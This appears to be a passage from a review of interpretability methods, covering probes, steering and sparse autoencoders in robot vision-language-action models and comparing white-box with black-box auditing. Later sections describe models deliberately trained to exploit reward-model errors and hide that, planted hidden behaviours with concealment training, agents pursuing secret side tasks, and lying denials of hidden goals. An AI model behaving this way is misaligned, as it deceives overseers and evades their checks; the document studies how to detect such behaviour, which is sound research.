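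Searching for signs of user unhappiness is more likely to find faults that upset people. It could miss conversations in which a user enjoys flattery or believes a false answer, because that user may never become unhappy. The judge's explanation of a failure is also based only on the text. In the case of the invented progress reports, the text was enough to establish that the promises were false, but not whether the model internally represented them as false.

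To diagnose such a case with white-box tools, the developer could replay the conversation on the same version of the model and use a deception probe or an NLA to read the activations where the false promise appears. If the fault began with an update, the developer could use model diffing to find which features had changed and steering to test whether they cause it. The developer could then search the training data for the source, as Anthropic did with the replies in the wrong language. The developer would need to have kept the exact version of the model and have permission to use the conversation.

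Sheahan describes no such step. Anthropic made its diagnosis before release, and Wang, Dubiński and Cheng and their colleagues created the faults or edits they studied. These studies provide evidence for separate parts of the process, but none follows a fault from a user's complaint through internal diagnosis to a lasting repair.

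## Use in robots

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It usually writes no text, so a monitor has no reasoning or reply to read. Its mistakes can break objects or injure people. Since 2025, researchers have applied probes, steering and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to these models, mostly in simulation and sometimes on real robot arms.

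### From camera images to movement

A developer starts with a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, and trains it to imitate recordings of expert robot movements. The model turns the patches of each camera image and the words of the instruction into tokens. Many models add tokens for the robot's position. The layers of a transformer then process all the tokens.

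Models then produce movements in different ways. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, outputs movements as tokens, much as a chatbot outputs words. Each action consists of seven tokens, three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Each token represents one of 256 possible values.

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a second, smaller transformer called the action expert, which reads from the vision-language model and produces a chunk of several upcoming actions at once. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe the method it uses, called flow matching. During training, the developer mixes a recorded action x₁ with random noise x₀:

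xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

The expert receives the mixture and learns to predict x₁ − x₀. If the noise is 0.2 and the recorded action is 1.0, the correct prediction is 0.8. When the robot is working, there is no recorded action, so the expert starts from noise and repeatedly moves it a short way in the predicted direction. Ten steps of 0.08 would move it from 0.2 to 1.0.

In classical robot control, engineers write equations relating joint angles to hand position and forces to motion, and a rule for computing the motor commands. If the arm misses a cup, they can check whether the estimate of the cup's position was wrong or the arm failed to reach it. A vision-language-action (VLA) model has no separate estimate to check, though its activations contain similar information. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues trained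 linear probes on four models that explained 81% to 100% of the variance in the hand's position. The probes predicted the upcoming action much less accurately, especially on data from real robots.

### Steering movements

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered VLA models through individual neurons. They compared the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream with the model's vocabulary, to see which words it makes more likely. One neuron promotes "mouse" and "keyboard". Training on robot data changed fewer than a quarter of the neurons to promote actions, even though the finished model outputs only actions. To steer the model, they grouped neurons that promote words such as "fast", "slow" or "up", and set every neuron in a group to a fixed value, whatever the input.

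They tested this with OpenVLA on ten long tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, using groups of 10 or 20 neurons and several strengths. The "fast" groups moved the arm 27.73% further on average than the "slow" groups, and 148.54% further in the best setting. The effect ranged from −0.091 standard deviations, which is almost zero and in the wrong direction, to 1.419, which is large. These figures compare the two groups with each other, so they do not show how much either one changed the arm's normal behaviour.

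The researchers then tested π0-FAST, a 3-billion-parameter model, on a physical robot arm, the UR5. They fine-tuned the model on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without labelling the variation, and ran ten trials per condition. Steering with the "low" group of neurons produced the lowest paths, and the "slow" group produced the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" groups had little effect, perhaps because the model's normal movements were already high and fast. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering, and steering with randomly chosen neurons had almost none. In the speed test, the robot executed only the unsteered actions while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done at each step, so the test doesn't show whether a slowed robot would still finish its task.

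Fixing neurons at one value applies the same setting whether or not the robot needs correcting. The controller that Buurmeijer and colleagues built checks first. A linear probe W predicts a property of the movement, such as how high the robot will lift an object. If the prediction is within the allowed range, the controller does nothing. If the prediction is too high, the controller adds the smallest vector that brings it down to the limit:

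u = (limit − prediction) × W ÷ ‖W‖²

Suppose the probe's weights W are (0.03, 0.04) and the activation is (2, 3). The predicted lift is 0.03 × 2 + 0.04 × 3 = 0.18 metres, and the limit is 0.10. Since ‖W‖² = 0.0025, the controller multiplies W by (0.10 − 0.18) / 0.0025 = −32 and adds the result, (−0.96, −1.28), to the activation. The new activation, (1.04, 1.72), gives a predicted lift of 0.10 metres. The arm's actual lift may still differ from this prediction.

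On a real arm with π0.5, the researchers ran 50 trials of each method on three tasks. The figures are how often the robot made the preferred choice:

| Preferred choice | Unsteered | Prompting | Fixed neuron groups | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a full coffee mug by the handle, not the rim | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
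| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The controller did better on every task than the fixed neuron groups, which use the method of Häon and colleagues, and it added only about 1% to computing time. Fitting its probe requires labelled trials of the same task. The researchers measured only whether the robot handled the right object, not whether it completed the blender or oven task. For a simple limit on lift height, clipping the commanded movement also worked well in simulation. The controller is more useful for choices that are hard to express as a limit on movement, such as whether to grip the handle or the rim.

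Steering can also make a robot succeed more often. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, recorded up to 10 successful and 10 failed attempts at each task and trained classifiers to tell their activations apart. They then steered π0.5 along the classifiers' directions, choosing the tokens where the classifiers were most accurate. The 15 simulated tasks had unfamiliar backgrounds or object positions, and the unsteered model succeeded at each of them between about 10% and 85% of the time. These are the averages:

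| Method | Success rate | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 44.4% | 134 ms |
| Steering in one random direction | 44.0% | not given |
| Choosing the best of 16 candidate actions | 58.6% | 1,075 ms |
| Steering with the difference in means | 62.6% | 136 ms |
| RoboIRS | 66.2% | 136 ms |

Success rose on 12 of the 15 tasks. On a real robot with changed visual surroundings, the model removed a memory module from a circuit board in 22 of 50 trials, up from 12, and unplugged a USB connector in 16 of 50, up from 6. Success across the two tasks rose from 18% to 38%, but the robot still failed in most trials.

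The classifiers were not a reliable guide to which way to push the activations. Lei and colleagues chose this by trial, and in 6 of the 15 simulated tasks and both real ones, the chosen setting pushed activations towards the side that the classifier associated with failure. They suggest that a direction may represent a quantity that a task needs in the right amount, so that either too much or too little can cause failure. As with text models, a direction that predicts an outcome need not control it in the expected way.

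Many quantities a robot has to represent, such as the position of its hand, vary continuously in several dimensions. An SAE feature is a single direction, so an SAE tends to split such a quantity among many features. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tests block-sparse features, each of which is a small group of directions, usually three. The group's strength shows whether a concept is present, and the position within the group shows which version of it is present. A gripper feature, for example, can also represent how far the gripper is open.

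In one experiment, the researchers told the robot to pick up one of two objects and put it in a basket. They edited a few features at the noun in the instruction to redirect the robot to the other object, and moved the objects and the basket before every trial. With block-sparse features, the robot chose the other object in all 60 trials and finished the task in 56 (93.3%). With ordinary SAE features, it chose the other object in 53 trials and finished the task in 45 (75.0%). When the researchers instead edited image tokens and measured only the first predicted movements, SAE features worked better on new scenes (97.3% of the reference effect, compared with 84.6% for block-sparse features), though this took more features.

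### Testing for memorised movements

Before using a robot, a developer needs to know whether it finds objects or repeats paths from its training data. Success rates can't distinguish the two if the objects are always where they were during training. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a model that reliably put a can of soup in a basket. When they moved the basket five centimetres, the model put the soup on the floor.

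Researchers recorded π0.5's activations during a successful attempt at task A. They then gave the model a new scene and the instruction for task B, and at every step replaced the activations in two layers of the action expert with the recorded ones. If the recorded activations represented something like "pick up the cup", the model could still look for the cup in the new scene. If they represented a path through fixed points in space, the arm would repeat its movements from task A.

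With the injected activations, the arm followed task A's path 99.6% of the time over 1,968 episodes, excluding the few moments when its movement matched both tasks about equally well. It completed task B in only 2.6% of episodes. Random vectors of the same size did not have this effect. The result depends on the model. In GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA, which connect the vision-language part to the action expert differently, the movement matched task A only 57.0% and 52.1% of the time. Both models failed task B every time, so the injected activations disrupted their behaviour without reliably making them perform task A.

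The researchers repeated the test with π0.5 on a UR10e arm. When they injected activations from stacking blocks and told the robot to put a soft toy in a bowl, it reached for the blocks in all 26 trials. With the tasks reversed, it performed the injected task in 18 of 26 trials. Without injection, it did not switch tasks in any of 49 trials. They also moved the object 10–15 cm from where it had been during recording. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, where its gripper closed on nothing or picked up whatever was there.

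These results show that the last layers of the action expert contain a movement planned in fixed coordinates. They are weaker evidence that the model normally ignores the images it receives. The replaced layers are the last two of 18, so the model has very little computation left to use the new scene, and replacing them is close to replaying the recorded commands. Without injection, the model on the real arm did go to the object's new position. The most likely explanation is that earlier layers work out a target from the images, but in unfamiliar layouts they often fall back on positions from training. Tests on a modified version of LIBERO, which Grant and colleagues cite, are consistent with this explanation. After small changes in object positions, two earlier models failed every task and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time.

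Changing the instruction gives more direct evidence that models rely on familiar scenes. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, completed 96% of tasks in a set where the scene made the goal obvious, but 12% in a set where the scene allowed several goals. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. Yet probes identified the type of instruction from the models' activations with over 99% accuracy, so the information was available but the models often did not act on it.

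Wulff and Cangelosi edited instructions in recorded LIBERO tasks and measured how much the movements predicted by π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 changed. Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had a large effect, while using more general wording or naming an object that was not in the scene had comparatively little. A developer who tests only correct instructions in familiar layouts would miss all of these weaknesses. Moving an object or changing a word reveals them without access to activations, and the injection experiments help to locate the cause.

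### Detecting failures while the robot works

Developers can use probes to monitor a VLA model for signs that its current attempt is failing, much as they use probes to monitor text traffic for misuse. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) wanted an alarm that also explains why the attempt is failing. Someone who sees a gripper close short of a bowl, for example, cannot tell whether the model misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early.

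MIND trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of individual tokens. The researchers list concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and label each recorded step with the ones that are true. A feature gets a concept's name only if the concept is true nearly every time the feature is active, and keeps the name only if this still holds in new attempts.

During a task, the monitor tracks whether each named feature is active, how much of the recent past it was active, and how often it switches on and off. A weighted sum of these numbers gives a failure score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score stays high for several steps. Because the score is a sum, the monitor can list the features that contributed most. If the feature for closing the gripper was active while the one for being near the bowl was not, the likely fault is that the robot decided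 to close it too early.

Ahmed and colleagues compared this with a monitor that reads the full activation without named features. These are the AUROC scores:

| Model and task | Named features | Full activation |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| OpenVLA, three sets of simulated tasks | 0.89–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated pot lifting | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated bell pressing | 0.72 | 0.63 |
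| π0.5 on a real arm, pot and lid on a stove | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5 on a real arm, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On the simulated π0.5 tasks, a monitor using the named features caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 95% and 6% for one using the full activation. If 50 of 1,000 attempts failed, the named features would give about 29 false alarms and the full activation about 57. The median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began with the named features and 25 steps after with the full activation. A timer that sounds when an attempt lasts longer than 95% of successful ones took 49 to 158 steps.

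The main results on the real arm are too uncertain to show whether the monitors did better than guessing. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the monitors had few examples of failure to learn from. On the stove task, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stepped in, and raised one false alarm. On the cup-stacking task, it missed every failure on the first cup.

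The explanations are less reliable than the alarms. A language model wrote short notes from the monitor's records, and these gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and 3 of 8 cases on the real stove task. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to a list of concepts too short to distinguish some kinds of failure.

Researchers also tested whether the named features affect the robot's movements. In OpenVLA, fixing a feature at a high value moved the arm as the feature's name predicted for 12 of 14 movements. In π0.5, it moved the arm along the right axis but in the opposite direction. A feature's name can therefore help explain a failure without indicating how to correct it. MIND has no recovery method, so the robot has to stop or call for help when the alarm sounds.

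### Changing what a robot learns

Developers usually have to fine-tune a VLA model for each new robot and workplace, often with few demonstrations. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) used activations to choose which parts of the model to train. Each attention layer contains several heads that separately gather information from other tokens. For each head, the researchers took the activation at one moment of a demonstration, found the most similar activations in other demonstrations, and averaged the actions that followed them. If the average was close to the correct action, they considered the head relevant to the task.

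The researchers kept the best 20 of 144 heads and trained only those heads and their associated MLP layers, using 20 demonstrations per task. They compared this with LoRA fine-tuning of all the heads, in 40 trials per task on a real robot arm. With π0, selective training did better on all five tasks, by 5 to 30 percentage points. With π0.5, it did better on four tasks, by 7.5 to 15 points, and slightly worse at pressing a button (85% compared with 90%). Some of these gaps amount to only two or three trials. Selective training took 14% to 21% less time, and the finished model runs at normal speed because the method doesn't read or change its activations during use.

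Success at putting a marker in a mug fell from 80% to 15% when the researchers picked 20 heads by a different method. Selective training did not make the robot much less sensitive to its surroundings. With unfamiliar objects on the table, π0.5's success at the marker task fell by 32.5 points after either kind of training, to 40% with selective training and 30% with ordinary LoRA.

Developers can also use a model's internal features to choose training data. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* describes a feature in π0.5 that becomes active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers searched a large set of robot demonstrations for moments when this feature was strongly active. They then fine-tuned the model without training it on the actions at those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens.

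The researchers closed the gripper by hand just before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. Leaving out the training data chosen by their method raised the average time from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds in the study's results table, though its text gives 1.89 and 14.25 seconds. Leaving out the same amount of data at random gave 4.34 seconds, and the best alternative method of choosing data gave 5.74. The model still completed all 20 ordinary trials. The researchers removed a useful behaviour to demonstrate the method, and a developer could use it in the same way to find examples that teach a harmful one.

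Steering is a quicker fix than retraining when a robot's surroundings change, but a steering vector may suit only one kind of failure. Lei and colleagues built a vector for placing a bowl on a plate against a changed background, and then used it when the objects had changed places. Success rose from 62% to 86%, probably because the robot was grasping the bowl inaccurately in both cases. Another vector corrected a robot that confused soup with butter, but it lowered success from about 59% to 46% in a robot that confused soup with salad dressing.

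### What differs from text models

Scarce data is one of the main constraints. People have to operate robots to produce demonstrations, and open collections are small compared with the text available for language models. Häon and colleagues used single neurons partly because an SAE needs a lot of training data. Testing also takes many attempts. To choose a steering strength, Lei and colleagues ran 20 attempts at each of five strengths for every simulated task. On a physical robot, that would be 100 supervised attempts per task before the steering was ready to use.

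Small errors matter more in robots because each movement changes what the robot sees next. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced OpenVLA's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA selects each action value from 256 options, so a slight error can change its selection, and the errors build up over many steps. In typical failures, the arm almost stopped moving, so the camera image stayed the same and the model remained stuck. π0.5, which produces continuous values, kept a success rate of at least 95% in the same test.

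Steering a robot too strongly can be dangerous. When Jin and colleagues switched off single features in π0.5's action expert, the success rate usually fell from about 96% to almost zero for features that were highly active or changed at key moments. Weakening the features gradually gave little finer control, because the success rate went from near zero to normal over a narrow range of strengths. On a real arm, the researchers limited the strengths they tried, since a poorly chosen one could cause large, sudden movements near people.

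A robot also has to choose its actions quickly. In Lei and colleagues' tests, π0.5 took about 134 milliseconds for each decision, and choosing among 16 candidate actions took more than a second. Steering is fast enough because it adds one or two vector operations per layer. A natural language autoencoder would be far too slow to use during a task, but engineers could use one on recordings afterwards.

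Most of these studies measure whether the robot succeeds, which can hide changes in how it moves. Jin and colleagues strengthened single features in π0.5 while it placed a bowl in simulation. In two tasks the robot lifted the bowl 6.1 and 7.2 cm higher on average, and it succeeded in all 50 trials. One of the two features was chosen at random. An arm that lifts a full bowl 7 cm higher could spill it or hit a shelf, so a developer who steers a robot this way needs to measure its path, speed and force as well as task success.

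## Comparison with black-box methods

White-box methods need access, tools and staff time that black-box methods don't, so a developer needs to know whether they find anything extra. Prompting usually beats steering for changing a model's behaviour. The evidence is more mixed for finding flaws the auditor knows nothing about and for detecting known kinds of failure, such as harmful answers or false claims.

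### The 2025 auditing game

To compare methods for finding an unknown flaw, researchers need a model whose flaw they planted themselves. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score replies. Marks and colleagues trained Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study that had found 52 errors in reward models, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They then rewarded Haiku for exploiting 47 of these errors and for hiding that it did so. Haiku also began to exploit the other five, so it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models score highly.

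Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, in which about one pretraining document in 10,000 came from the invented set. The fourth could only send prompts. The hours run until a team discovered that the model knew about the invented errors:

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
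| 1 | Weights, SAEs, training data | An SAE feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, SAEs, training data | SAE features and prompting | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Prompting and keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | No discovery | over 70 |

The game is better evidence for the value of training data than for the value of white-box tools, although the table seems to favour white-box access. Team 3 never used the weights. It wrote the opening words of the model's reply, phrased as private notes about what not to mention, and collected hundreds of continuations, some of which mentioned reward models and the Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when a coincidence of invented names led it to the documents. Team 4 could have used the same method, since the model describes the study in detail when someone asks about it by name. But without the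 training data, Team 4 had far more explanations to consider, such as the possibility that somebody had trained each odd habit into the model directly, which it could not rule out.

Marks and colleagues also found a simpler way to get Team 1's result. Team 1 had given the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which SAE features became active. When the researchers used the same sentence as a query in an ordinary semantic search, one of the invented documents was the 20th closest match. That search doesn't use the audited model, so Team 1's success does not show that the SAE revealed hidden knowledge. When the auditor had only an example of the behaviour, such as a conversation in which the model adds chocolate to an unsuitable recipe, the active features still pointed to the invented documents, while the search usually failed.

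### Repeating the audit without the training data

The SAEs in the game had been trained on data that included the invented documents. When other researchers later gave AI agents the same audit, the agents succeeded with such SAEs but failed with SAEs trained without the documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an SAE and an NLA on generic text and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with tools for chatting with the audited model and searching its training data. An agent succeeded if it reported that the audited model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

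Agents with an NLA could succeed without any training data, which agents with earlier tools had not reliably done. Typically, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the reply, and found that they described the habit as a known reward-model bias. SAEs did not reliably help, whatever other tools the agents had. They had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

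The NLA could name that idea because it began as a copy of the audited model, which had learned from the invented documents. Marks and colleagues had trained the model not to reveal its secret when replying as an assistant, but the NLA's verbaliser is a copy doing a different job. The verbaliser may have drawn partly on what it had already learned about the Oxford study, and not only on the activation. An auditor looking for a flaw can use the clue either way, but this possibility makes it weaker evidence of what the model was computing when it wrote the recipe.

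The simplest tool, a search of the pretraining data alone, also did very well. Agents with only this tool often tried "reward model" as a query and found the Oxford documents almost at once. They even did better than agents that could search all the training data, which assumed that the fault came from later training and mostly searched there. Adding an NLA helped the agents with all the data but not those with only the pretraining data.

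Other details limit the result. An NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but not reward models, so an auditor who chose that layer could have missed the cause. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. The researchers had revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules gave too little. The change is reasonable, but it favours the tool they were testing.

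### AuditBench

A single model with a single flaw can't show which tools work best in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, or scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour using either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained each model to conceal its behaviour by one of two methods. The milder method used replies with any confession removed, and the stronger one also penalised the original confessions.

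The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

Three of the black-box tools are prefilling, which supplies the first words of the model's reply, as Team 3 did; user sampling, which has the model write the user's next message; and text completion, which has it continue a plain document. The agent succeeded no more often with these tools than with chat alone (34.5% to 35.0%). The researchers then had another language model write many varied prompts for each tool, run them all and return the results to the agent. Success rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling, and no white-box tool did as well.

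The white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation directly into predicted words. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

- With behaviours planted by documents and mild training to conceal them, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Text completion with generated prompts reached 86.6%.
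- With behaviours planted by conversations and the same mild concealment, the white-box tools changed the average by less than a point.
- With the stronger concealment, the white-box tools lowered the average by 3.5 points for behaviours planted by documents and 3.8 points for those planted by conversations.

Text completion did so well on the first group because those models had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and a model that continues a document can reproduce such a description. This is a reason not to expect the same success on a real model, whose training data doesn't describe its flaws. Black-box tools also lost most of their advantage when the behaviour came from conversations and the concealment was strong. In that case, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

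The agent's behavior also explains part of the gap. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it, so the generated prompts mostly made up for its lack of initiative. It found white-box evidence harder to interpret. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent responded with general questions about code and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might get more from the same features, so these results depend on both the tool and the agent.

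Some white-box tools were misleading. Steering models towards honesty gave the lowest success rate, 22.3%, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent spent its time investigating those faults.

Whether white-box tools helped depended on the behaviour. In one version that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, whose features for AI governance led it to ask about policy. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with text completion and generated prompts. No white-box tool helped with models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. With user sampling and generated prompts, the agent found this behaviour in 15 and 14 of 16 runs on two versions, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at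 Anthropic. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracle used activations from 50 general questions. If none of these questions involved an Anthropic researcher, the activations may have contained little evidence of the behaviour.

*How to train your model organism* (2026), which planted biases in medical models, also found that the value of white-box tools depends on the type of flaw. All three of its white-box methods helped an auditing agent find racial biases, but steering lowered the recovery score for age biases by 0.21.

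### Predicting harmful answers

Known kinds of failure are easier to detect with white-box methods, because the developer can collect examples and train a probe on them. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models whose training on reasoning tasks had weakened their refusals. They then tested how well a model's reasoning could be used to predict whether its final answer would be safe. A linear probe made the prediction from the last layer's activation at the end of a sentence of reasoning. Several language models, smaller text classifiers and seven computer science graduate students made it from the text.

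Chan and colleagues used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the safe answers and rarely labels an unsafe one as safe. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 69 to 74 on three sets of requests, while the best text method on each set scored 52 to 65. In a smaller comparison with 100 training examples and 60 test cases, the probe beat both GPT-4.1 and the students. Students who had seen the labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, because they picked up on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

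The reasoning text was a poor guide because it often contained signs of both refusing and complying. A model might note that a request was illegal, decide not to help, and then help. Most text classifiers in effect judged whether the reasoning looked harmful, while the probe had learned which internal states came before a harmful answer in that model. The probe did not always lead on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. A text classifier scored 61.1 against the probe's 54.2 on one model, and the two were about equal on another.

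*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested probes against stronger monitors on a different task. Agents worked on ordinary computing jobs, and in some runs the researchers also told them to pursue a secret side task. After each step, the researchers added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and the probe read the agent's activations at the answer. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another. The best monitors that read the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976 and cost far more to run.

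Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probes on up to about 153,000 labelled transcripts, and accuracy rose as they added more. The probes' lead over the text monitors is small, and the monitors did not see the agent's reasoning. The researchers withheld it because they expect future models' reasoning to become less informative. Where the reasoning reveals the side task, a monitor that reads it could close the gap. The researchers also excluded Claude Opus 5.5 as a monitor because it blocked too many requests.

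### Probes against prompts and output confidence

A developer can also ask the monitored model itself to classify a text. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI compared this method with several probes on GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions, and to classify the sentiment of film reviews. For the black-box baseline, they asked the model a yes-or-no question and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No".

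The baseline was strong when there were few labelled examples. With enough examples, all the main kinds of probe could beat it, by a wide margin on false answers. One explanation is that the model gets only the name of a category, while a probe also learns from labelled examples which cases human reviewers put in that category. For false answers, the model's activations apparently contained signs of error that its verdict didn't reflect.

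A hybrid that Tillman and Mossing call prompted probing worked best when there were few training examples. It adds the question to the text and trains a probe on the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. This requires an extra pass through the model. If that takes too much compute, they recommend a probe on SAE features that uses each feature's highest activation in the text. The SAE probe matched prompted probing when there were plenty of examples, but it did worse than a plain probe on the last token when trained on English and tested on other languages.

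The baseline could have been stronger, since Tillman and Mossing spent little effort on the wording and did not let the model reason before answering. They also mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best method on harassment and violence. Fine-tuning is a black-box method, and it is often the realistic alternative for a developer with many labelled examples.

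For false answers, an even cheaper black-box signal is the model's confidence, meaning the probability that it gave to the words it wrote. This requires access to those probabilities, which not every provider offers. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared confidence with linear probes on 500 trivia questions:

| Model | Parameters | Probe (AUROC) | Confidence (AUROC) |
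|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence outperformed the probes in the five larger models. It is based on the whole answer and needs no training, whereas each probe was trained on at most 500 examples and used only one of the first five positions of the answer. These probes were also much weaker than those in Tillman and Mossing's tests, which were trained on about 8,000 examples with activations from a far larger model. Most of the models Roy and colleagues tested were small and several years old, so the result is stronger evidence about weak probes than about probes in general.

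Unlike confidence, a probe can give a warning before the model generates any text. The signal was weak at that point, with AUROC scores of 0.630 for Qwen2.5 and 0.663 for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, but it might still be enough to trigger a lookup before the system answers.

Roy and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by steering along the direction that separated true from false answers. They tried six strengths in each of the seven models and corrected no wrong answers. They steered at a single token in a single layer, so a broader intervention might do better. But Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that steering can't supply a fact the model never learned.

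Results that favor probes need the same care. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes scored between 0.904 and 0.925 on the hardest of four tests and at least 0.997 on another. On that other test, a black-box method that samples several answers and checks whether they agree did no better than chance. The paper attributes that failure to its own test procedure, so the gap doesn't show that probes would do better in a fair comparison.

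### What each kind of evidence can show

A black-box test samples a model's behaviour. If a model behaves well on 100 random prompts, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misbehaves on fewer than about 3% of such prompts (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If a flaw appears on one prompt in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of triggering it. Testers improve their odds by choosing prompts cleverly, as with the generated prompts in AuditBench, but they have to guess which kinds of prompt might matter.

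A strength of black-box tests is that failures need little interpretation. If a model writes instructions for a weapon, evaluators can recognise the failure without working out what the model's internal features mean. Behaviour can also reveal a model's reasons if the tester has a hypothesis to design the test around. Marks and colleagues gave their model a news article about a newly invented reward-model error, then asked it about an unrelated article. The model began to exploit the new error, which it would not have done if it had only memorised the 47 habits from its training.

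White-box readings can pick up a flaw that isn't affecting the current reply. On 100 ordinary chat questions, Marks and colleagues found two SAE features for reward-model errors that were active at the start of the assistant's reply more than 90% of the time. But auditors also have to choose the inputs on which they read activations, and they may miss a concept that those inputs don't activate, as the models that favour Anthropic researchers illustrate.

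Activations can also contain information that is missing from a transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts looked alike, so a reader could not tell which denial was a lie. A probe on the activations flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. A black-box auditor could still ask the lying model other questions, but would have to find one that exposes the lie.

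*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) formalizes this advantage by comparing an ideal monitor that sees the prompt and the model's written reasoning with one that also sees the activations. The second monitor can be more accurate only to the extent that the activations contain information about the outcome that the text lacks. Since the text and the weights together determine the activations, the activations mainly add information about the weights, which is what differed between the two models that denied the same goal.

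Although more information never hurts an ideal monitor, it can make a real one perform worse, as when false leads distracted the AuditBench agents. The value of white-box evidence also depends on how well it is interpreted. Probes and SAEs miss what they were not built to find, and NLAs and activation oracles sometimes produce made-up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may hold some information in a form it can't express in words, such as the trigger for a planted backdoor. Failing to find something with these tools is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

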